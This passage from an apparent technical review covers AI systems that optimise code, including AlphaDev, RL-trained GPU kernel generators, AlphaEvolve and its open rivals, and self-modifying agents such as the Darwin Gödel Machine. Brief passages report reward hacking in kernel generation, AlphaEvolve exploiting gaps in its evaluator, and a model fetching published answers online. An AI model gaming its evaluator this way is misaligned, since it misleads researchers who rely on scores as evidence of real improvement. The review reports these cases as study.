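Counting instructions is a good substitute for timing only for some programs. In the supplement to their paper, Mankowitz and colleagues report correlations of 0.98 or higher between length and running time for routines that sort a fixed number of items. These routines have no branches, so they run the same instructions whatever the input. For routines that accept up to three, four or five items, which need branches, the correlations were 0.65, −0.02 and −0.68. Among the routines for up to five items, longer programs tended to be faster. On a contest problem, AlphaDev's program had 29 instructions but was faster than a human-written one with 13, because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions.

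For the branching routines, the reward therefore had to be based on measured running time. During training, each timing combined 1,000 measurements across ten machines, and Mankowitz and colleagues took the fifth percentile, the value that only 5% of the measurements fall below. They reasoned that interference from other programs nearly always adds time, so low measurements are closest to the true running time. Timing every candidate this way would have been too slow, so they also trained the network to predict running time, and AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. The resulting routines for up to three, four and five items ran 3.9%, 5.3% and 5.8% faster than the human versions.

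The neural network was not always necessary. Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a modern superoptimizer that edits programs at random. The superoptimizer did not find the best programs when it started from nothing, but when given a good human program it matched AlphaDev on three, four and five items and used less computing. AlphaDev kept its advantage on the branching routines, where it explored at most 12 million programs while the random search explored up to 31 trillion.

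The team translated the three fixed-size routines into C++ and submitted them to libc++, LLVM's standard C++ library, which accepted them. It was the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. Their own benchmarks give these changes in running time:

| Processor | Data | 5 items | 16 items | 262,144 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | 32-bit integers | −70.9% | −9.1% | −1.0% |
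| Intel Skylake | floating-point numbers | −71.1% | +2.1% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8 | 32-bit integers | −61.0% | −4.6% | −1.7% |
| ARMv8 | floating-point numbers | −59.2% | −3.8% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2 | 32-bit integers | −69.7% | −2.7% | no clear change |
| AMD Zen 2 | floating-point numbers | −78.6% | −9.7% | −0.8% |

The gain is small for long lists, and the new code is slightly slower for floating-point numbers on the Intel chip. AlphaDev's discoveries explain only part of even the large gains on five items. On the Intel chip, the time to sort three integers fell by 55%, but AlphaDev removed only one of the routine's 18 instructions, or less than 6%. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the saved instruction and the absence of branches. People already knew how to sort without branches, as the 18-instruction version does, so most of the gain probably came from adding a known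 technique to the library.

### Reinforcement learning for GPU kernels

Since 2025, much of this work has moved to GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics chip. Neural networks spend most of their running time in these kernels, so a faster kernel saves money. A slower reference version usually exists, so an evaluator can compare the two versions' outputs and running times. The network trained to write the code is now a language model that writes the whole kernel, often in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its chips.

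*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) sets out a typical reward. A kernel that does not compile gets a fixed penalty, and one that fails some tests gets a penalty that depends on the share it passes. For a kernel that passes everything, the evaluator takes the median of five timings and computes

reward for speed = log₂(time of the sequential program / time of the kernel), limited to between −0.5 and 4.

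The reward is the logarithm of the speed-up, and the stated upper limit, a 16-fold speed-up, implies that the base is 2. A kernel that is twice as fast receives a reward of 1, and one that is four times as fast receives 2. The limit prevents a single extreme measurement from dominating the training, but a 100-fold speed-up then receives no more than a 16-fold one. Because the comparison is with a sequential program on an ordinary processor, a kernel can be 16 times as fast and still be slow for a graphics chip, and improving it further doesn't increase the reward.

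Many of these systems turn rewards into weight changes with a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same task, and each answer gets the weight

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes every piece of an answer with a positive weight more likely, and every piece of one with a negative weight less likely.

Noisy timing is especially harmful here because dividing by the standard deviation scales the noise up to the size of a real difference. If the reward is minus the running time and four kernels take 9, 10, 10 and 11 milliseconds, their weights are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Four equally fast kernels with measured times of 9.9, 10, 10 and 10.1 milliseconds get the same weights. Over many groups such errors tend to cancel out, so they mostly waste training. But if code can change the measured time without making the kernel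 faster, the errors no longer cancel out, and the model learns to write such code. *Kevin* (2025), one of the first projects of this kind, describes reward hacking as prevalent in kernel generation.

Measured speed also gives a network little information to learn from. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that GRPO and two related methods performed poorly at this task. Each kernel's reward is a single number, which sets how strongly to weight the whole answer but doesn't show which lines made it fast. *CUDA-L1* instead uses a contrastive method, which learns from comparisons between kernels. The paper also found that the five random inputs used in earlier work were too few to check correctness.

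Programmers rarely write a fast kernel on the first attempt, so Kevin's training lets the model revise its kernel over several attempts, using feedback from running each version. An early version may be slow but contain an idea that a later version turns into fast code. According to the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), Kevin's training assigns reward across the attempts, so that an early version can be rewarded for the results it led to.

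*CUDA Agent* (2026) trains a coding agent in a development environment with automatic checks and a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. The comparison is with PyTorch, the most common software for running neural networks. According to the survey, the agent's kernels were faster than PyTorch in its ordinary mode on 99% of tasks at the easiest level of KernelBench, a public benchmark. CUDA Agent's developers also report consistent gains over PyTorch's optimising compiler, which is harder to beat. The survey mentions another system, CUDA-L2, whose developers report beating cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix operations, on the workloads they tested. If independent timing confirms this, it is the most impressive of these results, because Nvidia has strong reasons to make cuBLAS fast.

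### Training during the search

All these methods train a network first and use it afterwards. A model can also keep training while it searches for a solution to one problem. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) does this by combining evolutionary search with reinforcement learning. It uses the evaluator's scores both to select which programs stay in the archive and to update the model's weights through GRPO. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, leaves its models' weights fixed.

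The problems come from mathematics, and the aim is a better output rather than a faster program. One problem is to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each training step generates 512 programs, 16 new versions of each of 32 parent programs. At most 16 programs run at once, and on one task each could run for up to 350 seconds. If all 512 programs used the full time, a single step would take over three hours.

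Close to the best known solution, most changes make a program worse, and a model could learn to play safe by returning the best program unchanged. The evaluator therefore penalises any copy of a program already in the archive. The reward also has to distinguish between solutions that are all nearly as good as the record. For a task in which a low score s is good, it is

reward = 3 × ((U − s)/(U − L))^α,

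where U and L are limits chosen by hand and the fraction stays between 0 and 1. With U = 3.2, L = 1.4557 and α = 3, an improvement from 3.1 to 3.0 adds about 0.004 to the reward, while an improvement from 1.6 to 1.5 adds 0.46. This suited the larger of the two models in the experiments, which has 8 billion weights. The smaller one, with 1.5 billion, never got near the record and did better with α = 1 and a narrower range.

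Here are the larger model's results, from three runs with each setting:

| Task | Better | Average, fixed weights | Average, training | Best, fixed weights | Best, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.6359541 | 2.6359840 | 2.6359834 | 2.6359857 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.5491 | 1.5210 | 1.5084 | 1.4930 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9418 | 0.9444 | 0.9434 | 0.9469 |
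| Determinant of a 29 × 29 matrix | higher | 0.5515 | 0.5696 | 0.5733 | 0.5764 |

The autocorrelation inequalities concern how strongly a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. The trained runs did better on every task, although they had 65 steps and the others had 100. This comparison is based on the number of programs generated and leaves out the computing used to change the weights.

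ThetaEvolve's best circle packing scored 2.63598, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586, and used a much smaller model. ThetaEvolve also beat AlphaEvolve in runs where the model's weights were fixed, so training explains little of that record. Training helped an even smaller model far more, raising its best packing from 2.25 to 2.52. Yiping Wang and colleagues also improved AlphaEvolve's bound for the first autocorrelation inequality from 1.503164 to 1.503133, but only when they started the search from AlphaEvolve's solution. Without it, they reached 1.5068.

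*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) also trains a model on the problem it is trying to solve. The researchers had outside specialists review their results, including members of GPU Mode, a community of GPU kernel writers. Such a review is a useful safeguard when a method trains a model directly against one evaluator, because any flaw in the evaluator can affect what the model learns.

### How far the training carries over

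MLGO has the best evidence of transfer to other software. Without retraining, the network also reduced the size of three other Google applications, of Clang, and of programs in SPEC 2006, a standard benchmark collection. Four months later, after both the applications and the compiler had been actively developed, it still beat the old rule, though by less on some programs. It probably helps that the network makes the same narrow decision everywhere, because a call with constant arguments looks much the same in a search engine as in a compiler.

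Shypula and colleagues kept all 41 of their test problems out of the training data, so their models learned more than the answers to particular problems. But the test programs came from the same kind of contest as the training programs. About 26% of the changes they examined by hand dealt with input and output, typically replacing C++'s standard routines for reading and printing with faster ones from C. That helps a short contest program that reads a long list of numbers, but it would do little for a program that spends most of its time on other work.

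Besides sorting routines, AlphaDev produced a routine for decoding numbers in Google's Protocol Buffers data format. It ran about three times as fast as the human-written version on inputs holding a single value. This is evidence that the training method works on another problem. Because the team trained AlphaDev again for each task, the result does not show that what a network learns from sorting helps with decoding.

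ThetaEvolve tests more directly whether the training helps on other problems. Yiping Wang and colleagues took the smaller model after 150 steps of training on circle packing, froze its weights and used it to search on new problems. On average it did clearly better than the original model, and often as well as a model trained on the new problem itself. To check whether the model had only learned to produce edits in the required format, they trained another copy with a reward for correct format alone. On the third autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, that copy averaged 1.678, against 1.677 without training and 1.641 with the real reward. Training that always started from the same initial program, instead of from the archive, did worse than no training. The model therefore seems to have learned how to make the next small improvement to a program that is already good. The new problems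 were still mathematical optimisation tasks with the same scaffold and the same kind of evaluator, so the results don't show whether this skill would help with a database or a web browser.

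## Experiments with language models and evolutionary search

Most systems that combine language models with evolutionary search, unlike ThetaEvolve, keep the model's weights fixed and change only the programs, so researchers can use a commercial model they cannot retrain. An archive stores the results of the search as ordinary code, and later prompts include some of the better programs as examples.

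### Twenty-six circles in a square

Many of these experiments include the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Yiping Wang and colleagues trained ThetaEvolve on this problem. An answer lists two coordinates and a radius for each circle, 78 numbers in all. The evaluator checks that every circle lies inside the square and that, for each of the 325 pairs, the distance between the centres is at least the sum of the two radii. Then it adds up the radii of all the circles.

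Five rows of five circles with radius 0.1 fit into the square and score 2.5. A 26th circle with radius 0.0414 fits into the gap between four of them, which brings the total to 2.5414. No packing can score more than √(26/π), or about 2.877, because 26 circles with a larger sum of radii would have a total area greater than the square's. According to Yiping Wang and colleagues, the best packing known before these systems dated from 2012 and scored 2.634.

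### FunSearch

Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the basic design in 2023 with FunSearch, which searches for a program that builds the answer rather than for the answer itself. For the circles, that program would be a function that returns the 78 numbers.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, illustrate the advantage of searching among short programs with a problem about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The task is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. The usual method adds or removes one line at a time, and it often gets stuck at a messy graph that no single change improves. The best solution, called the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a short description as code, while many of the messy graphs may have none, so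 a search among short programs can avoid many of them. Each call to a language model takes far more computation than moving a line, but the search may need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. It drew millions of samples from small models trained only on code, and gave them no context except earlier solutions. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, in which the goal is to find large sets of points with no three in a line. It also found better rules for online bin packing, in which each item must go into a bin before the next one arrives. The evolved function scores every bin that has enough room, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. A common handwritten rule, Best Fit, chooses the bin with the least room left.

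### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can evolve whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, and thousands of samples are enough. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that looks like this in simplified form:

```
archive.add(start, evaluate(start))
while budget remains:
    parent, examples = archive.sample()
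    prompt = build_prompt(parent, examples)
    edits = language_model(prompt)
    child = apply(edits, parent)
    scores = evaluate(child)
    archive.add(child, scores)
```

A person supplies the starting program and the function `evaluate`. Special comments in the code mark the start and end of each block that the system may change, and the rest of the code stays the same. The starting program has to run, but it can be very crude. For the circles, it could return the five-by-five grid.

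Each prompt contains the parent program, several other programs from the archive, their scores, and instructions on how to propose a change. Users can add equations, advice or whole research articles. The model can also write some of the instructions, which the system evolves in a separate database. In Novikov and colleagues' example, the task is to improve a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version whose classifier was right on 79.6% of images, the current version, whose classifier was right on 86.2%, and an instruction to suggest a new idea. The model replies with a larger network and a different training method.

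The model replies with passages to find in the parent program and the text that should replace each one. If the program is very short, the model can rewrite all of it. AlphaEvolve used two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and so produces many candidates, while Gemini 2.0 Pro is slower but sometimes makes a much better suggestion.

Evaluation can proceed in stages, with each candidate moving on to harder tests only if it does well on easy or small ones. This saves a lot of computing, because a full evaluation may take around 100 hours of processor time. Another language model can grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity. The evaluator can also return several scores, which Novikov and colleagues found often helps even when only one score matters. They suggest that programs that do well by different measures tend to be built differently, which gives the model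 more varied examples.

An archive that kept only the highest scorers would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve's archive uses ideas from two older methods that prevent this. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell. An island model runs several populations side by side and occasionally copies good programs between them. Novikov and colleagues do not give the exact rule for choosing parent programs, saying only that it has to balance improving the best programs against exploring new ones.

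### Evolving a search method

The best packing of 26 circles probably has no simple description, so it is hard to find a program that writes down the coordinates directly. For problems like this, AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, and the best solution found so far, and its score is the best solution it reaches from there. One slow call to a language model can then start a fast search through millions of arrangements.

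Early in a run, the programs that score best tend to be those that make large gains from a poor start, while later they tend to be those that fine-tune a good solution. The final result often comes from a chain of such programs, so the last one might do badly if someone ran it from a random start. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that the search becomes harder to interpret. The solution remains easy to check, because anyone can test the 78 numbers without knowing where they came from. AlphaEvolve's packing scored 2.63586, 0.07% more than the record from 2012.

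### Removing parts of the system

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve matter by removing them one at a time, a type of experiment called an ablation. On matrix multiplication they tried five reduced versions:

- one that always gave the model the starting program instead of earlier results
- one without added context about the problem
- one without evolved instructions
- one that could change only a single function
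- one that used only a small model.

All five ablated versions did worse than the full system. The first two also did worse on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

These results average only three runs per setting, and both tasks are hard, with progress taking many steps. They support using earlier results as parents for such tasks. But Novikov and colleagues did not compare their archive with a simpler way of choosing parents, so the ablations do not show that the archive needs to be so elaborate.

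### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of smaller 2 × 2 matrices, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers.

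Any method of this type corresponds to a sum of simple terms, called a tensor decomposition, with one term for each multiplication. AlphaEvolve began with a standard program that gradually adjusts the numbers in the terms to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each new version on several matrix sizes from several random starts. It recorded the smallest number of terms that worked and how many starts reached it. The successful version for 4 × 4 matrices came after 15 rounds of changes, which included adding random noise and a penalty for numbers that are not multiples of one half.

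The evaluator rounds every number to the nearest whole or half before checking the result, so the method is exact. For 4 × 4 matrices, the check consists of 4,096 equations, which a computer can verify without rounding errors. Verifying them proves that the method works for all matrices of that size, so tests with sample matrices are unnecessary.

Novikov and colleagues tried 54 combinations of sizes. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 of them, matched it for 38 and did worse on two. Here are some of the results:

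| Matrices | Fewest multiplications before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 by 3 × 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 9 | 104 | 108 |
| 6 × 6 by 6 × 6 | 153 | 156 |

Another group independently found a method with 90 multiplications for the fourth row at about the same time.

Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more for large matrices, because the method can be applied to blocks, then to blocks within those blocks, and so on. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has five such levels, so the number of multiplications falls from 49⁵ to 48⁵, or by about 10%. The time saved could be much smaller, since this count excludes additions and data movement.

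The number 48 was not itself new. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a trick based on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each of the 16 entries in the product of two 4 × 4 matrices needs two multiplications of the form (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁), which makes 32. The products x₁x₂ depend only on a row of the first matrix, and the products y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so each can be calculated once and reused. That adds 8 + 8 multiplications, for a total of 48. But this method assumes that x₂y₂ equals y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices, so it fails when the entries are themselves matrices, or blocks. Novikov and colleagues mention in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but that none of them could be applied to blocks. An earlier DeepMind system had found a method with 47 multiplications that does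 work on blocks, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. For real matrices, the method would therefore be slower than Strassen's. Later in 2025, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted it into one that uses 48 multiplications and no complex numbers.

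### Mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%. Many of the matched solutions are probably already the best possible. The size of the improvements varies a lot:

| Problem | Better | Record before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon that holds 12 smaller ones | lower | 4.000 | 3.942 |
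| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 |
| Sums and differences of finite sets | higher | 1.1446 | 1.1584 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |

The percentages also depend on the choice of problems. Most of the new results are for problems suggested by two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to set them up.

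Both took part in the larger study by Georgiev and colleagues, which covers 67 problems and includes the failures. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of the problems and improved on it for several. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most, which is an important practical advantage, even though Georgiev and colleagues think experts could have found some of the improvements with older methods.

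On the first autocorrelation inequality, a small model needed about twice as many calls as a large one, but each piece of text it read or wrote cost 15 to 30 times less. The cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run the small model many times, for a few dollars in total. A harder problem was to make a Nikodym set as small as possible. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The small model never found the most elaborate solutions to this problem.

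A hint improved AlphaEvolve's results on the same problem. On a grid of q × q points, where q is the square of a prime number, its sets at first had only about q log q fewer points than the full grid. Georgiev and colleagues then added to the prompt that a saving of about q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets with a saving of that order, and eventually matched the known result. Georgiev and colleagues report that the system always did better when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt.

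AlphaEvolve can also look for a program that works for every size of a problem. The evaluator then scores each candidate on many sizes. Showing the model earlier solutions only for small sizes made the programs generalise better. In one case the system found a general construction for three-dimensional Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. Another Google system, Deep Think, produced a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so mathematicians had to check it by hand.

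Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding solutions that were within reach of current mathematics but nobody had had time to look for. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. It also performs poorly when the score doesn't show whether a candidate is getting closer to a solution, and it sometimes exploited gaps in the evaluator instead of solving the problem.

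### ShinkaEvolve and the circle record

DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so other researchers have built open versions. Robert Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve in 2025. It rejects candidates that are too similar to earlier ones and learns during the run which of several language models to call. On the circle-packing problem, it reached 2.635983 after 150 generations, at a cost of about $12.

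ShinkaEvolve's check allows circles to overlap by up to 10⁻⁷, while AlphaEvolve's allows no overlap. Reducing every radius by 10⁻⁷ would remove any overlap and lower the score by 0.0000026, far less than ShinkaEvolve's lead of 0.00012 over AlphaEvolve, so the improvement is real. OpenEvolve, another open version, allows overlaps of up to 10⁻⁶, which can raise the score by up to 0.000026. Ranking records that differ only in the sixth decimal place therefore requires applying the same check to both.

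### Much simpler searches

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether these systems need so many parts by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt 2,000 times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next 20. It does this for ten rounds and then starts again from scratch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs as parents.

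Each method had $20 per problem, the same basic prompt and models from the Gemini 2.5 family. These are the results on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper:

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
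| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances, 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
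| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

All three methods tied on two problems. On the other seven, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and lost on three, while independent sampling beat it on two and lost on five. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a few of these results might change if they repeated the experiment. The results suggest that sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve perform about equally well, but they give no reason to think that independent sampling does too.

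The comparison with AlphaEvolve is much weaker. Sequential sampling matched or beat its published results on four of the nine problems, but DeepMind has not said how much those results cost. AlphaEvolve probably had the advantage of a far larger budget and more expert knowledge, but it used the older Gemini 2.0 models. On the kissing number problem, all three $20 searches ended far below even the earlier record of 592, so a cheap search is not enough for every problem.

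These results are compatible with DeepMind's ablations. Sequential sampling also builds on earlier programs, and it did better than independent sampling on four problems and worse on two. Gideoni and colleagues question the elaborate procedures for choosing parents and managing the archive. They found a similar pattern on ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of difficult optimisation problems such as route planning. With 50 programs per task, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni did part of this work as an intern at Sakana AI, and Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs, so they are unlikely to have set it up badly.

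### Hints and problem formulations

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circles gives the best known score as 2.635, suggests larger circles in the centre and smaller ones at the edges, and names suitable optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve reached its record in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three runs with a prompt that only stated the task. This is weak evidence on its own, because if four of six runs succeed, those four will include all three runs with hints one time in five by chance.

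The same advice lowered the simple methods' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.63590 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice to prevent the mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. In an earlier version of the study, Gideoni and colleagues helped independent sampling much more by giving it a function that calculates the best radii for any given set of centres. It then reached ShinkaEvolve's record with 1,000 samples. Once the centres are fixed, finding the radii is a standard problem that software can solve exactly, so the search has to find only 52 numbers instead of 78.

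The largest effect came when people reformulated a problem. The uncertainty inequality concerns how early a function and its Fourier transform (a description of the function as a mixture of waves) can both stop being negative. Mathematicians had built candidate functions from a few standard terms, and a search had to find the best weight for each term. AlphaEvolve used this approach to lower the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the three $20 searches reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid rounding errors. With this formulation, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement nearly 20 times as large as the one from search alone.

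Gideoni and colleagues also tested a limit of 0.1 on the radius of each circle, and all three methods ended at the same score. They give it as 2.514, which is probably a misprint for 2.541, because the simple grid with its one small extra circle obeys the limit and already scores 2.541. In a separate trial without the limit, OpenEvolve also scored 2.541 after 300 generations, no better than the grid.

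### Newer systems

Gideoni and colleagues cite a 2026 study as later support for their findings. In it, George Tsoukalas and colleagues, several of whom worked on AlphaEvolve, found that a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

Other developers have made the search procedure itself adaptable. *EvoX* (2026) describes a system that changes how it chooses parents and varies programs during a run. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of seven mathematical problems within 100 iterations, though again nobody outside DeepMind can compare the costs. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and let an agent rewrite its selection rules, memory and diagnostic tools during a run, while the evaluator and budget stay fixed. They report that Organon beat competing search systems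 on all ten ALE-Bench tasks, with an average score 20.5% higher than EvoX's.

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent write its own test cases, run a candidate program on them and revise it before submitting it to the evaluator. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the model cannot run the candidates it writes. Peng and colleagues compared their system with a version that was identical except that the agent could not run experiments. One of the tasks was FunSearch's bin-packing problem, with test cases that the agent never saw. Each version submitted 90 candidates per run, with five runs for each of three models. The version with experiments produced better programs on average with every model, both on the hidden cases and on new ones. Because the two versions differ in only one respect, this is stronger evidence for a particular design choice than a comparison between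 two whole systems.

The circle problem has become less useful as a test, because a high score from a system that can search the web may show only that it found the answer online. Gideoni and colleagues could rule out memorised answers because their models' training data ended in January 2025, before DeepMind published AlphaEvolve's packing. *EvoDuet* (2026) combines evolutionary search with web searches, and in one of its runs the model looked for the published coordinates so that "the next program can use a verified solution directly".

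It is also unclear whether the problem needs a language model. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) examines how well general-purpose optimisation software solves packing problems that a person has written as equations. Such software can often also calculate a limit that no solution can exceed, and can sometimes prove that a solution is the best possible. An evolutionary search that reaches 2.63598 provides no such limit, so it cannot show whether a better packing exists.

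## Experiments with systems that change themselves

Besides improving other programs, a system can try to change its own weights, or improve its own scaffold the way it would improve a sorting routine.

### An improver that improves itself

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues built STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), a small system that improves its own code. It starts with a short program, the improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. The improver is a program too, so STOP also runs it on its own code. The model's weights stay the same. STOP scores an improver by how well the programs it produces do on a set of test problems. An improver that asks for five new versions instead of one will usually produce better programs, so a fair comparison gives each improver the same number of calls to the model.

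Reports on systems that change themselves can make three different claims. The weakest is that the new version solves more tasks than the old one. A stronger claim is that the new version is a better improver, meaning that it makes larger improvements than the old one when given the same program and resources. The strongest is that improvement is accelerating, so that each improver is better than the last by a growing margin.

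Rising scores show that agents are getting better at the tasks, but not that they are getting better at making improvements. If four successive agents solve 20, 35, 42 and 45 tasks out of 100, each after the first is better than its parent, although the gains shrink from 15 to 7 to 3. The smaller gains don't mean the later agents are worse at making improvements, because the remaining tasks are probably harder. Comparing two agents on this ability requires giving them both the same system to improve.

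### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that the tasks used for scoring in systems like STOP don't always require the skills needed for self-improvement. They therefore use a coding agent, score it on coding tasks, and have it edit its own code. The design depends on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself.

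The first agent is deliberately simple. It consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, and a scaffold with two tools. One runs commands, and the other shows and writes files but can edit a file only by replacing all of it.

The archive starts with this agent alone. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, and the parent produces a changed copy of itself. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

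weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solved 20%. The search therefore favors agents with high scores but also returns to those with few working children. Every agent with a score below 100% has some chance of being chosen.

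A separate model, OpenAI's o1, chooses what the parent should change. It reads the parent's code, a log of a task the parent failed, the patch the parent wrote, and the results of the benchmark's own tests. It then describes one general improvement in the form of a bug report, and the parent carries it out. o1's prompt also includes the text of the private tests, so o1 could in principle suggest hard-coding the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the changes by hand and found no sign of this.

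Testing an agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects, costs about $350. Like AlphaEvolve, the system therefore tests in stages. It starts with ten tasks from the web framework Django. If the agent can still edit code, the system adds 50 more, half from Django and half from Sphinx, a documentation tool. If the agent solves more than 40% of the 60 and is among the two best in the archive, the system adds another 140. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages, the system uses only two stages, of ten and 50 tasks.

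The agent can rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow, but not the model's weights, the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents, the archive or the step in which o1 suggests improvements. The original Gödel machine could have replaced any of its software if it first proved that the change would be an improvement.

### What it achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system:

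| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Many of the improvements are ones a programmer might have suggested at the start. The system rewrote its editor so that it could view a range of lines and replace a single passage. It also changed its procedure to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. The second change makes each task more expensive, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the first one.

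The best agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but worse than the best closed systems. All these results come from models that are several generations old, and SWE-bench turned out to have serious flaws.

The Polyglot scores show how much selection can inflate a result. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, which includes those 50. The starting agent solved 14.2% of the full benchmark. If the best agent solved the same 19 of the 50 tasks again, it solved only about 29% of the other 175. This is still twice the starting agent's score, so most of the improvement is real.

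Removing the archive hurt the system most. Without it, one bad change affected every later agent, and the system made almost no progress. The full system recovered from two setbacks on SWE-bench, in rounds 4 and 56, when an agent in the line that led to the best one scored lower than its parent.

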